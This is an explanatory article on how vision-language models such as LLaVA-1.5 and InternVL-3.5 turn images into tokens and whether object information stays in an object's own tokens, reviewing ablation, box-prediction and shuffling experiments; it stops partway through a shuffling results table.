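# Where object information sits among the image tokens of a vision-language model

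## How an image becomes tokens, and what it means for object information to be local

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text. Most open vision-language models join an image encoder, which turns pixels into vectors, to a large language model, which generates the answer one word-piece at a time. A small network called the projector maps the encoder's outputs into the language model's input space. Each resulting vector is a visual token, which represents one small square of the image or a block of neighbouring squares that the model has merged.

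Suppose a photograph shows a dog in the lower left corner. The information that there is a dog might be in the tokens from that corner, spread across the tokens of the whole image, or concentrated in a few unusual tokens that summarise the scene. Its location affects how a model can draw a box around the dog or judge whether the dog is left of a chair, and whether a person can check the model's answer by looking at particular tokens. Nearly all the evidence comes from models of about 2 to 24 billion parameters that are free to download, which lets researchers edit their internal states. We don't yet know whether it carries over to the far larger commercial systems.

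### From pixels to tokens in LLaVA-1.5

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues built from public components and data (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Its design is simple enough to explain by following one image patch at a time.

LLaVA-1.5 encodes images with CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It uses the version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 24 patches along each side, or 576 in all.

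Photographs are rarely square, and accounts of how LLaVA-1.5 handles this differ. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the image to a square, while *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes padding it. Cropping a 640 by 480 pixel photograph removes a quarter of the picture, and after resizing, an object 80 pixels wide becomes 56 pixels wide, or four patches. Padding keeps the whole picture, but a quarter of the 576 tokens then cover blank border, and the same object becomes 42 pixels wide, or three patches. Working out which tokens cover an object therefore requires using the same rule the model used.

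The encoder is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update the vector at every position. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers, and the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model, Vicuna, has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and the projector, a two-layer network, converts each one into a visual token. The original LLaVA used a single linear layer as its projector (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The projector handles each patch vector separately, so it cannot move information from one patch to another.

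The language model then receives one long sequence: a fixed system prompt, the 576 visual tokens row by row from the top left, and the user's question. Its layers update every position by the same rule, which Neo and colleagues write as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds, and $f_i^l$ is what a small feed-forward network adds. Attention is the only step that mixes positions: it computes a weighted sum of vectors from elsewhere in the sequence, and a token "attends to" another when the other's vector enters that sum. The feed-forward step works on each position alone. The running total at a position is its residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next word-piece.

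The token covering a dog's ear keeps the same position at every layer, but its vector at layer 25 is different from its vector at layer 5. The model's computation doesn't guarantee that the later vector still encodes information about the ear.

### How other designs differ

LLaVA-1.5 keeps one token per patch. Later models usually merge patches to save computation, and many encode the image more than once. InternVL-3.5, the other family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied, merges each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into one token. It also cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, encodes each separately, and adds a thumbnail of the whole image at the same size. Each tile, like the thumbnail, yields 16 by 16 tokens, so the language model receives 1,792 visual tokens for six tiles and a thumbnail. An object has tokens in the thumbnail and in every tile it falls into, so removing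 the object's tokens means removing both sets.

Gemma 3, from Google, merges more patches into each token. Its encoder takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, and according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), the model passes a fixed 256 vectors per image to the language model. The configuration printed there shows 4 by 4 pooling of 14-pixel patches, so each token averages over a 56 by 56 pixel square. Molmo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pools 2 by 2 windows and combines features from two depths of its encoder (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Molmo2*).

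Models also differ in how they record where a patch came from. A transformer has no built-in representation of position, so the encoder has to supply one. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLaVA-1.5 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5's encoder adds a learned vector for each position in a fixed grid, which works for only one image size. Qwen2.5-VL instead rotates the vectors that attention compares by an amount that depends on row and column, so that the comparison reflects how far apart two patches are in each direction. This works at any image size.

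### Where information can spread

Attention mixes positions in two places along this path, and the rules differ between them.

In the encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch in every layer. A vector passes through more than twenty of these layers before it leaves CLIP, so the patch over the dog's ear may hold information about the sofa, and the patch over a blank wall may hold information about the dog. A token's position in the image therefore guarantees only where its residual stream began.

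The language model in LLaVA-1.5 uses a causal mask, which comes from text generation, where a word must not depend on the words after it. The mask adds a term $M_{ij}$ to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$. The term is zero if $j$ is at or before $i$. If $j$ comes later, the term is minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes the same mask in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, with the same order of system prompt, images and question.

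For an image in row order, an object's information can therefore move right along its own row and down to the rows below inside the language model. Because the mask applies in every layer, the information can never move up, or left within a row. If a token above the dog holds information about the dog, that information got there in the encoder. If the language model builds a summary of the whole image at some visual token, that token must come late in the order, and only the last one can draw on all 576.

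Because the model is causal and the question comes after the image, the 576 visual tokens have the same hidden states whether the user asks about the dog or the weather. Any selection of the object relevant to the question therefore has to happen at the text positions.

In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-style models in which attention inside the language model did not update the visual tokens, though text could still attend to them. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, average scores fell from 39.3 to 24.9 on vision-centred benchmarks and from 27.4 to 10.7 on tests of reading text and charts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each average fell by only 4.2 points. The mixing among visual tokens that the mask allows is evidently useful, and the smaller model depended on it more. However, the experiment doesn't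 show whether information about an object reaches tokens outside it, since the dog's tokens may mostly be exchanging information with each other.

### Models that attend in both directions

Some models drop the causal mask for images. This dates back at least to *SimVLM* (2021), which let all tokens in an initial stretch of the sequence, including the image, attend to each other. PaliGemma, an open Google model of just under 3 billion parameters, does the same for the image and the prompt, so the task can influence how its image tokens are represented (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, *PaliGemma*, 2024). Gemma 3 is more restrictive. Its attention runs both ways only between tokens of the same image and is causal otherwise, according to a comment in the source code of vLLM, an engine for running language models. Its visual tokens therefore still do not depend on a question that follows them.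 Clark and colleagues let visual tokens attend to each other in both directions in Molmo2 and report notable gains from it.

*Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) let visual tokens attend to later visual tokens at inference, in models trained with a causal mask. Scores on two image-comparison tasks rose from 16.2 to 16.7 and from 16.6 to 18.1. The gains are small, but it is mildly surprising that the change did not lower the scores.

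Most of the evidence on locality comes from models with causal attention, especially LLaVA-1.5. In PaliGemma and Gemma 3, information can flow up the image as well as down, so findings about where information ends up in LLaVA-1.5 need to be tested again in those models.

### Counting tokens on the grid

The arithmetic of the grid matters for reading any of the experiments. With rows and columns numbered from zero and a grid $W$ tokens wide, the patch at row $r$ and column $c$ has index

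$$i = rW + c$$

A square object in LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel image might be 56 pixels wide, with its top left corner 112 pixels from the left edge and 140 from the top. Dividing these distances by the patch width of 14 pixels gives column 8 and row 10, so the object's first token has index 10 × 24 + 8 = 248. The object fills exactly four rows and four columns, or 16 tokens: 248 to 251, 272 to 275, 296 to 299, and 320 to 323. In the sequence, these tokens form four separate runs, with 20 other tokens between consecutive runs.

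If the object shifts five pixels right and five down, it stays the same size but touches five columns and five rows of patches. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count a token as part of the object if the outline overlaps its patch by even one pixel, and by that rule the object now has 25 tokens. The token at the bottom right corner is counted even though its patch contains only 25 object pixels out of 196, which makes it 87 per cent background.

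Researchers often add a buffer, a ring of neighbouring tokens one or two wide, in case the encoder has moved information just past the outline. Some papers call it padding, which has nothing to do with padding the image to a square. The buffer grows quickly:

| Where the object's edges fall | Object tokens | With a one-token buffer | With a two-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On patch boundaries both ways | 16 | 36 | 64 |
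| Off the boundaries in one direction | 20 | 42 | 72 |
| Off the boundaries in both directions | 25 | 49 | 81 |

For the aligned object, a one-token buffer adds 20 tokens to the original 16, so more than half of the tokens a researcher then removes lie outside the object. The averages in the work of Neo and colleagues follow the same pattern, rising from 12.6 object tokens to 33.4 with a one-token buffer and 60 with a two-token buffer. The problem is worse with coarser tokens. In an InternVL-3.5 thumbnail, an object one sixth as wide as the image spans three or four of the sixteen tokens in each direction, and a one-token buffer around it takes in a good part of the scene.

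Seven of the 20 buffer tokens around the aligned object, the six in the row above and the one directly left of token 248, come before every object token in the sequence. The causal mask therefore prevents the language model from passing object information to them, though it can pass some to the other 13. If an experiment finds that the buffer matters, the seven early tokens can matter only through what the encoder put there or through the surroundings they depict.

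### Four things "local" can mean

Papers call object information "localized" after showing different things. Locality is the degree to which information about an object is in that object's own tokens, while localization is the task of stating where the object is, usually as a bounding box. Locality covers four separate claims, and an experiment that supports one may not test the others.

One claim is necessity, meaning that the model fails without the object tokens. Let $S$ be the set of object tokens, and let $A(T)$ be the model's accuracy when only the visual tokens in $T$ keep their content and an average visual token replaces each of the others. Necessity then means that $A(\text{all except } S)$ is far below $A(\text{all})$.

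The tokens in $S$ are sufficient if $A(S)$ is close to $A(\text{all})$. Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. If the encoder has copied the dog's identity into a few background tokens, the dog's own tokens may be sufficient but not necessary. If the model needs both a blurry grey shape and the desk around it to answer "mouse", the shape's tokens are necessary but not sufficient.

Object information can also be local in the sense of being readable, meaning that some method decodes a single object token to the object. Whether this works depends heavily on the method. Kim and colleagues compared visual tokens at the language model's input with its vocabulary and found that the nearest entries were strings such as "_status", with a similarity of only about 0.1. At the model's output, tokens over a cat decoded to "tail" and "belly". A token can therefore matter to the answer even when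 one decoder returns noise for it, and it can also decode neatly to a word that the model never uses.

Persistence is the claim that any of these still holds in later layers. Replacing a token at the input removes its content from every layer that follows, so this kind of experiment cannot show how long the information stays in place. If the object tokens pass everything they hold to the final position by layer 15, removing them at the input would ruin the answer, but removing them at layer 20 would not change it. The claim that object information is local would then be true at the input but false, or at least irrelevant, in the last third of the network.

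### Two rival hypotheses

Neo and colleagues framed the question as a conflict between two findings about image encoders. Their hypothesis of object-centric localization (locality, in the terms above) rests on work by Joseph and Nanda in 2024, who studied image transformers without a language model attached. They found that the late-layer tokens at an object's location tended to line up with the vector for that object's class, although the models were not trained for this. This suggests that object information sits in the tokens where the object is. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder was trained to sort images into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and was not the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses.

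The competing hypothesis comes from Darcet and colleagues, who found in 2024 that some image transformers, including a CLIP variant, produce a few patch tokens with vectors far longer than the rest. These high-norm tokens, which Neo and colleagues call register tokens, tend to lie over background and appear to hold information about the whole image. A language model attached to such an encoder might rely mostly on them and make little use of the tokens over the dog.

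The two hypotheses differ on which tokens a model can do without. In Neo and colleagues' tests, which asked models to name objects, removing object tokens did much more harm than removing high-norm ones. A third possibility is that object information is spread thinly over many ordinary tokens, in which case neither small set would be essential. The first two hypotheses could also both be true. For example, the dog's tokens could hold information about the dog while the high-norm tokens hold the fact that this is a living room. A model might then depend on the dog's tokens to name the animal and on the high-norm tokens to describe the scene.

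## Removing the tokens that cover an object

If the information about a dog sits in the dog's own tokens, erasing their content should stop a model from reporting the dog, while erasing the same number of tokens elsewhere should not. Neo and colleagues ran this test on two LLaVA-type models, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues later ran a version with different controls and a newer model family. Both groups edited the tokens after the projector and before the language model's first layer, so their results describe the tokens as the language model receives them.

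The approach is older than these models. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) replaced object regions with an average feature vector in five earlier multimodal transformers. This harmed the prediction of masked caption words much less than removing the whole image did, but the harm grew as they replaced more of the regions overlapping the object.

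### Choosing images the model cannot guess

Neo and colleagues drew photographs from the training set of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with outlined and labelled objects. They kept images with fewer than four annotated objects, one of which had to be the only object of its kind and cover between 1,000 and 2,000 square pixels. They equate this area with 2 to 4 per cent of the image, which is right for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In the 336-pixel image that LLaVA-1.5 takes, it would be 0.9 to 1.8 per cent. The selected objects are small in either case, covering an average of 12.6 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens.

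A model can name an object without seeing it, for example by inferring a mouse from a keyboard and a screen. To control for this, Neo and colleagues made a copy of each image with noise covering the target object. They kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the copy. According to the paper, 4,318 images remained.

The filter makes the results easier to interpret, since every correct answer depends on the object's pixels. But it also removes the images in which the surroundings reveal what the object is, where the object's own tokens matter least. The losses Neo and colleagues measured are therefore probably larger than they would be on ordinary photographs.

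### Replacing tokens with an average

Let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be the visual tokens of one image, and let $S$ be the set of positions under test. Neo and colleagues gave the language model a modified sequence:

$$e'_i = \bar{e} \;\text{ for } i \in S, \qquad e'_i = e_i \;\text{ for } i \notin S$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the visual tokens that the model produces for 50,000 ImageNet images, so it does not depend on the photograph being tested. Replacing tokens with this average is called mean ablation. For the 56-pixel object in the earlier example, it replaces 16 tokens with $\bar{e}$ and leaves the other 560 unchanged.

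Setting the tokens to zero would have been simpler, but the model might then answer wrongly only because the input was malformed. Visual tokens in these models typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a block of zeros would be unlike any input from the language model's training. Using the average token avoids most of this problem, but averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a vector with a smaller norm, and a solid block of identical tokens is itself unusual.

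Neo and colleagues applied the replacement to the object tokens alone, to those tokens plus a buffer of one or two tokens, and to random tokens as a control. Random tokens are a weak control because they mostly cover background. Sixty random tokens include only about 1.3 of the 12.6 object tokens on average.

As a tougher comparison, they used integrated gradients, a method that ranks inputs by their influence on an output. In its standard form, the method starts from a neutral input $e^0$, moves to the real input $e$ in small steps, and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each token along the way. With 50 steps, the score for token $i$ is

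$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i^0) \cdot \frac{1}{50} \sum_{k=1}^{50} \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\left(e^0 + \tfrac{k}{50}(e - e^0)\right)$$

For $F$, Neo and colleagues used the score the model gave "Yes" when asked whether the object was in the image. They then replaced the tokens with the highest scores, whether or not those tokens covered the object.

### Three ways of asking

They measured the damage with three tests, each comparing the model's answer before and after the replacement:

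- **Free description.** The model describes the image, and the answer counts as lost if the object's name appeared in the original description but not in the new one. The name has to match word for word, so a model that switches from "sofa" to "couch" registers as a loss.
- **Yes/no question.** The model says whether the object is in the image, and the answer counts as lost if it changes from "Yes" to "No".
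- **Short question.** Neo and colleagues picked 100 images by hand and wrote questions such as "What is on the bench?" They began the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object, and they avoided objects that the question itself suggests, such as a pillow on a bed.

The second model, LLaVA-Phi, has the same overall design but uses Phi-3 as its language model. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong, so higher numbers mean more damage. The caption in the paper describes the opposite direction, but the paper's column headings and text treat the numbers as decreases. The token counts are averages for LLaVA-1.5 in the first two tests.

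| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, yes/no | LLaVA-1.5, short question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes/no | LLaVA-Phi, short question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 |
| Object and one-token buffer (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 96.2 |
| Object and two-token buffer (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
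| Random (60) | 7.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Random (100) | 7.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Random (250) | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls by over 70 per cent when the model loses the object's tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, losses that large occur only when a buffer of neighbouring tokens is removed too. Removing only the object tokens reduced accuracy by a third on descriptions and short answers and by 15 per cent on yes/no answers. The loss in free description passes 70 per cent only with the one-token buffer, when about 62 per cent of the replaced tokens lie outside the object. The yes/no loss stays below 70 per cent even with the two-token buffer.

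Replacing an average of 12.6 object tokens damaged LLaVA-1.5's descriptions more than replacing 250 random tokens, which is 43 per cent of the image. Replacing 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients also did less damage than replacing the object's tokens and a one-token buffer around them, an average of 33.4 tokens. Replacing the high-norm tokens, the other proposed location of object information, hardly changed the answers.

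### How many images lie behind the percentages

The LLaVA-1.5 figures seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. For the object tokens, with and without a buffer, every LLaVA-1.5 percentage in the description and yes/no tests matches a whole number of images out of 39. In the description test, 33.33, 71.79 and 76.92 per cent are 13, 28 and 30 out of 39. In the yes/no test, 15.38, 51.28 and 64.10 per cent are 6, 20 and 25 out of 39. Any multiple of 39 would also fit, but with 78 images the counts would all have to be even. The random-token figures for free description fit 41 images, which suggests a slightly different set.

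The short-question figures are consistent with a total of 90, which would make sense if LLaVA-1.5 initially answered 90 of the 100 hand-picked questions correctly. The LLaVA-Phi figures are consistent with totals of 1,140 images for description, 488 for the yes/no question and 53 for the short question.

This is an inference from the rounding of the printed percentages. The paper doesn't give these totals, and its description of the experiment doesn't mention a smaller sample. Answers that were wrong from the start don't readily explain the gap either, because the noise filter should already have removed those images.

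If the total is 39 images, the LLaVA-1.5 figures are imprecise. In free description, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the loss is about 21 to 49 per cent when only the object tokens are removed, and about 56 to 83 per cent when the one-token buffer is removed too. The intervals don't overlap, so the buffer makes a difference, but the size of that difference is uncertain. The larger LLaVA-Phi samples show the same ordering, with 47.5 per cent lost without the buffer and 82.9 per cent with it, so the main finding does not depend on the 39 images.

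### A second study, with inpainted controls

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5. They used COCO's validation set, after checking that none of the models had trained on its images. They first corrected the set's annotations, which miss some objects and outline others coarsely. They then dropped objects that filled less than 0.4 per cent or more than 60 per cent of the image, images with a side shorter than 200 pixels, and images with more than one object of the target kind. This left 6,403 objects in 3,560 images.

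To control for guessing, they erased each target object and filled the gap with plausible background using an inpainting network called LaMa, rather than covering the object with noise. They kept an object only if a model identified it in the original image but not in the inpainted copy. Across 1,720 images, 2,248 objects passed this test for all three models. Inpainting is arguably the better control, because a model can still infer from a rectangle or silhouette of noise that something was there.

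To test identification, they asked each model to list the objects in the image from COCO's categories, and counted the answer as correct if the list included the target's name. They avoided the yes/no question because the models answered "yes" too readily. After the object was inpainted out of the image, the models still reported it 56 to 70 per cent of the time when asked about it directly, compared with 27 to 45 per cent when asked for a list. A bias towards "yes" could also explain why the yes/no results changed least in LLaVA-1.5 in the earlier study.

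The researchers again used mean ablation. For InternVL-3.5, they replaced the object's tokens in both the thumbnail and the high-resolution tiles. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model still listed.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Object, shrunk by one token | 55.3 | 65.5 | 81.9 |
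| Object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object and one-token buffer | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Object and two-token buffer | 10.6 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| Chosen by gradient (8% of tokens; 16% for InternVL) | 44.0 | 49.2 | 71.0 |
| Random (8% of tokens; 16% for InternVL) | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 |

For the LLaVA models, the object tokens make up 8 per cent of the image on average, or about 46 tokens, so these objects are much larger than those in the earlier study. Removing the object tokens reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers by two thirds. Removing random tokens lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three random draws.

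The gradient baseline performed surprisingly badly. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the 48 per cent of tokens with the highest gradient scores, LLaVA-1.5 7B still listed 32 per cent of the objects and InternVL-3.5 listed 60 per cent. Removing the object tokens alone reduced performance more in both models. Neo and colleagues had introduced integrated gradients as a stronger baseline than random tokens. It is stronger, but it doesn't find the set of tokens whose removal would reduce performance most. It scores tokens individually, so if several tokens carry the same information, removing a few of them may have little effect.

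The filter kept only objects that all three models had identified in the original images, so the baseline should be close to 100 per cent. It is 58 to 83 per cent, and the gap remains unexplained. Perhaps the filter used a different prompt or criterion from the final test. If so, some objects may have passed the filter even though the models could still guess them from context when asked for a list.

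The same pattern held for 1,957 objects from Pascal VOC, an older image collection, but more answers stayed correct. Removing the object tokens cut accuracy from 73 to 31 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 83 to 55 for LLaVA-1.5 13B, and from 97 to 53 for InternVL-3.5. Pascal VOC has only 20 categories, which may make correct guesses more likely.

*CircuitProbe* (2025) applied mean ablation to language models that take video, using an average over 10,000 ImageNet images, and again the object's tokens mattered far more than random ones. It used a different rule for choosing tokens, counting a patch only if it lay entirely inside the object's bounding box. This rule leaves out patches that the box cuts through but includes any background inside the box.

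### Copies of the same information

Shrinking the mask by one token removes the object's interior but leaves its outer rim. For the LLaVA models, this removes 3 per cent of the image tokens on average. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B and 1.5 points in InternVL-3.5, and rose by 0.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 13B. Removing the rim as well then lowered accuracy by 34 to 49 points.

The object's tokens probably repeat much of the same information. A model can identify a dog from the tokens along the dog's edge, without those in the middle of its body. The middle tokens might also be enough without the edge, but neither study tested this.

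Small objects complicate this reading. An object only two tokens wide has no interior, so the shrunken mask is empty and the model's answer cannot change. The smallest objects in the set cover 0.4 per cent of the image, little more than two LLaVA patches. The average loss therefore includes objects that are too small for the test to be informative. The result would be more convincing if the paper broke it down by object size.

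Tests on InternVL-3.5, which encodes each image as both a thumbnail and high-resolution tiles, give separate evidence that object information is repeated. Removing the object's tokens from the thumbnail alone lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and removing them from the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6 points. Removing both sets lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate losses. Each view evidently holds enough information to name most objects when the object's tokens are removed from the other.

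Repetition also helps explain why the random controls had so little effect. When Neo and colleagues replaced 250 random tokens, they removed about 43 per cent of each object's tokens on average, yet LLaVA-1.5 changed none of its yes/no answers. A small drop after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the removed tokens held no information about the object, because other tokens may have held the same information.

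### Why the buffer matters

In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, removing the first ring of about 21 extra tokens more than doubled the number of answers lost, from 13 to 28 if the total is 39. Also removing the second ring, of about 27 tokens, lost only two more. So most of the buffer's effect comes from within one token of the object.

Imprecise object masks are the simplest explanation for the buffer's effect, but they can't fully explain it. COCO's outlines are rough in places, and a fin or a strap that the annotator left out falls into the buffer. Patches that the outline cuts through may also fall there if the rule for choosing object tokens leaves some of them out. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues corrected the annotations and counted any patch that the outline touched by even one pixel as part of the object, and removing the one-token buffer still lowered their models' scores by another 8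 to 16 points.

The encoder could supply the rest, since its attention can pass information about the dog to a patch of lawn beside it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* found that the encoder's signal about where objects are is spread across the visual tokens, including those over background, though this evidence concerns layout and not identity.

Removing the buffer could also hurt performance even if the encoder had passed no object information into it. The patches around an object show its immediate surroundings, such as the hand holding a cup or the lead attached to a dog, which help to identify it. The model may rely heavily on these patches when the object's own tokens are missing.

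An experiment could separate some of these explanations by removing the buffer but keeping the object. Accuracy should barely change if the buffer only duplicates information in the object tokens, but it should drop if the surroundings are essential evidence. Neither group reported this condition.

The two studies disagree about the effect of removing only the object tokens, without a buffer. In LLaVA-1.5, this destroyed a third of the correct descriptions in the earlier study and two thirds of the correct list entries for the 7-billion-parameter model in the later one. Object size probably accounts for part of the difference. An object of 12.6 tokens has a long edge for its area, so a large share of its information could lie just outside the mask. The broader rule for counting object tokens would also widen the difference. The prompts differ as well, so the contribution of each factor can't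 be determined.

### What the model still gets right

After losing every object token, the three models still listed 19 to 33 per cent of the objects. Also removing a one-token buffer around each object lowered the range to 11 to 24 per cent, so part of the remaining information must come from the area next to the object. Removing a second ring lowered the range only slightly more, to 11 to 21 per cent, although by then the LLaVA models had lost a fifth of their visual tokens. If the encoder's leakage fades with distance from the object, most of what remains at that stage probably comes from something other than leakage.

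The obvious explanation is that the model guesses the object from context. The inpainting filter should have prevented this, but the low baselines raise doubts about how well the filter matched the test. The list format also makes guessing easier, because a model that names many plausible categories for a kitchen scene will sometimes include the missing one. The ablation may also leave a clue that inpainting does not, because the replaced tokens form a patch of identical vectors in roughly the shape of the object. For example, a long, thin patch under a person standing on a wave suggests a surfboard.

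The two sizes of LLaVA use the same image encoder, but when the object tokens were removed, the smaller model kept a third of its baseline accuracy and the larger one kept nearly half. When the one-token buffer was removed as well, the proportions were much closer, at 19 per cent for the smaller model and 23 per cent for the larger. The larger language model therefore seems to make better use of the tokens just outside the object, though the two versions also have separately trained projectors, which could matter.

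### Needed is not the same as enough

These experiments test only whether the models need the object tokens. Neither group tested whether those tokens are enough to identify an object, which would require keeping them and replacing all the others.

That test would be harder to interpret. Keeping only the 16 tokens of the earlier example means filling the other 560 positions with copies of one vector, which is much further from a normal input than replacing 16 tokens. A success would be easier to interpret than a failure, because a model might fail either because the scene around the object is missing or because the input is unlike any it trained on.

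Salazar (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, argues that removing parts of the input can reveal what a model is able to do, which may differ from what it normally does. When the dog's tokens are removed, a model may infer the dog from the lead and the lawn, even though it would have ignored them in the intact image. The 19 to 33 per cent of answers that survived the removal are therefore poor evidence of how much the models normally use the surroundings. They do show that, for some objects, the rest of the image was enough for a model to recover.

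## What bounding boxes and spatial answers need from an object's tokens

Context can help a model name a dog whose tokens have been removed. It helps much less with locating the dog's edges, so drawing a box around an object is a stricter test of locality than naming it. Judging whether the dog is left of a chair should fall in between, because it requires only a rough position.

### Scoring a predicted box

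Schaumlöffel and colleagues gave their three models the same COCO objects as in the naming test and asked for the bounding box coordinates of each. They compared the predicted box $P$ with the true box $G$ by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(P \cup G)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 if the boxes don't overlap and 1 if they coincide. A prediction succeeds at a threshold if its IoU exceeds it, and the localization score is the average success rate at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

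The strictest threshold, 0.9, allows only very small errors on small objects. For the 56-pixel square in the earlier example, a box of the right size placed one patch (14 pixels) too far to the right has an IoU of 0.6, so it succeeds at 0.5 and fails at the other two thresholds. A shift of only three pixels gives 0.898, which still fails at 0.9. A box that is one patch too large on every side has an IoU of 0.44 and fails at all three thresholds.

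### Boxes without the object's tokens

The table shows the localization score, in per cent, after mean ablation of the same token sets as in the naming test.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object, shrunk by one token | 31.7 | 43.7 | 72.4 |
| Object | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Object and one-token buffer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
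| Object and two-token buffer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Chosen by gradient (8% of tokens; 16% for InternVL) | 15.8 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Random (8% of tokens; 16% for InternVL) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 70.5 |

Without the object tokens, each model kept about a sixth of its box score but between a third and a half of its naming score. Removing the one-token buffer as well cut box scores almost to zero, while the models still named 11 to 24 per cent of the objects. This fits the suspicion that much of the remaining naming score is guesswork from context, which doesn't help with coordinates.

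Mean ablation leaves a block of identical tokens, so one worry is that the models could draw their boxes around that block. The low scores also indicate that they did not do this regularly, because they would then have kept much of their score.

Predicting bounding boxes was more sensitive than naming objects to the loss of particular tokens. For the box task, Schaumlöffel and colleagues computed the gradient scores with respect to the box coordinates. Replacing the highest-scoring 1 per cent of tokens, about six, lowered LLaVA-1.5 13B's performance by 8.2 points, while replacing a random 32 per cent lowered it by 7.1.

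As in the naming test, removing the object's interior tokens had little effect, lowering scores by 3 to 4 points for the LLaVA models and hardly at all for InternVL. The averages again include objects too small to have an interior, which makes the drop look smaller. A box depends only on an object's edges, so it makes sense that the outer tokens are enough.

Results on Pascal VOC were similar, with one exception. Removing the object tokens cut the box score from 52 to 10 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 64 to 19 for LLaVA-1.5 13B, and from 86 to 26 for InternVL-3.5. In InternVL, however, replacing an equal number of gradient-chosen tokens lowered the score about as much, to 27 per cent. The published scores don't show whether many of those tokens lay on the object anyway or InternVL's boxes also depend on a few tokens elsewhere.

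### Enlarging an object with its own tokens

Removing tokens shows that a model needs them to predict a bounding box, but not how it uses them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore tried to change the predicted box without changing the photograph. They overwrote each background token in a ring around an object with a token drawn at random from inside the object, so an enlarged face might have an eye token below the mouth. They tested rings one and two tokens wide and repeated this with ten random draws.

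They then compared each predicted box with the true box and with versions of the true box enlarged by one or two tokens. In all three models, the predictions agreed best with the box enlarged by one token after one ring of copies, and with the box enlarged by two tokens after two rings. For a 16-token object, the two-token ring adds 48 misplaced copies, which make up three quarters of the enlarged object, and the models still boxed the whole region as the object.

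Each copied token came from elsewhere in the object, so any position information the encoder had left in it was wrong for its new place, but the boxes still grew. The language model therefore probably locates a token mainly by its slot in the sequence and uses the token's content to decide whether it belongs to the object.

The experiment doesn't control for the loss of background. Overwriting the ring adds object tokens, but it also erases the background that showed where the object stopped, and that alone might make the box grow. Filling the ring with average tokens, or with tokens from another object, would show how much of the growth depends on the ring's tokens matching the dog inside it.

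### Shuffling tokens

In the next test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept all the tokens but shuffled their order, either within the object's mask or across the whole image. They shuffled the tokens at the language model's input, after the encoder had processed the intact picture. The figures are averages over three random shuffles.

| Task | Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
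|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Boxes | Within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
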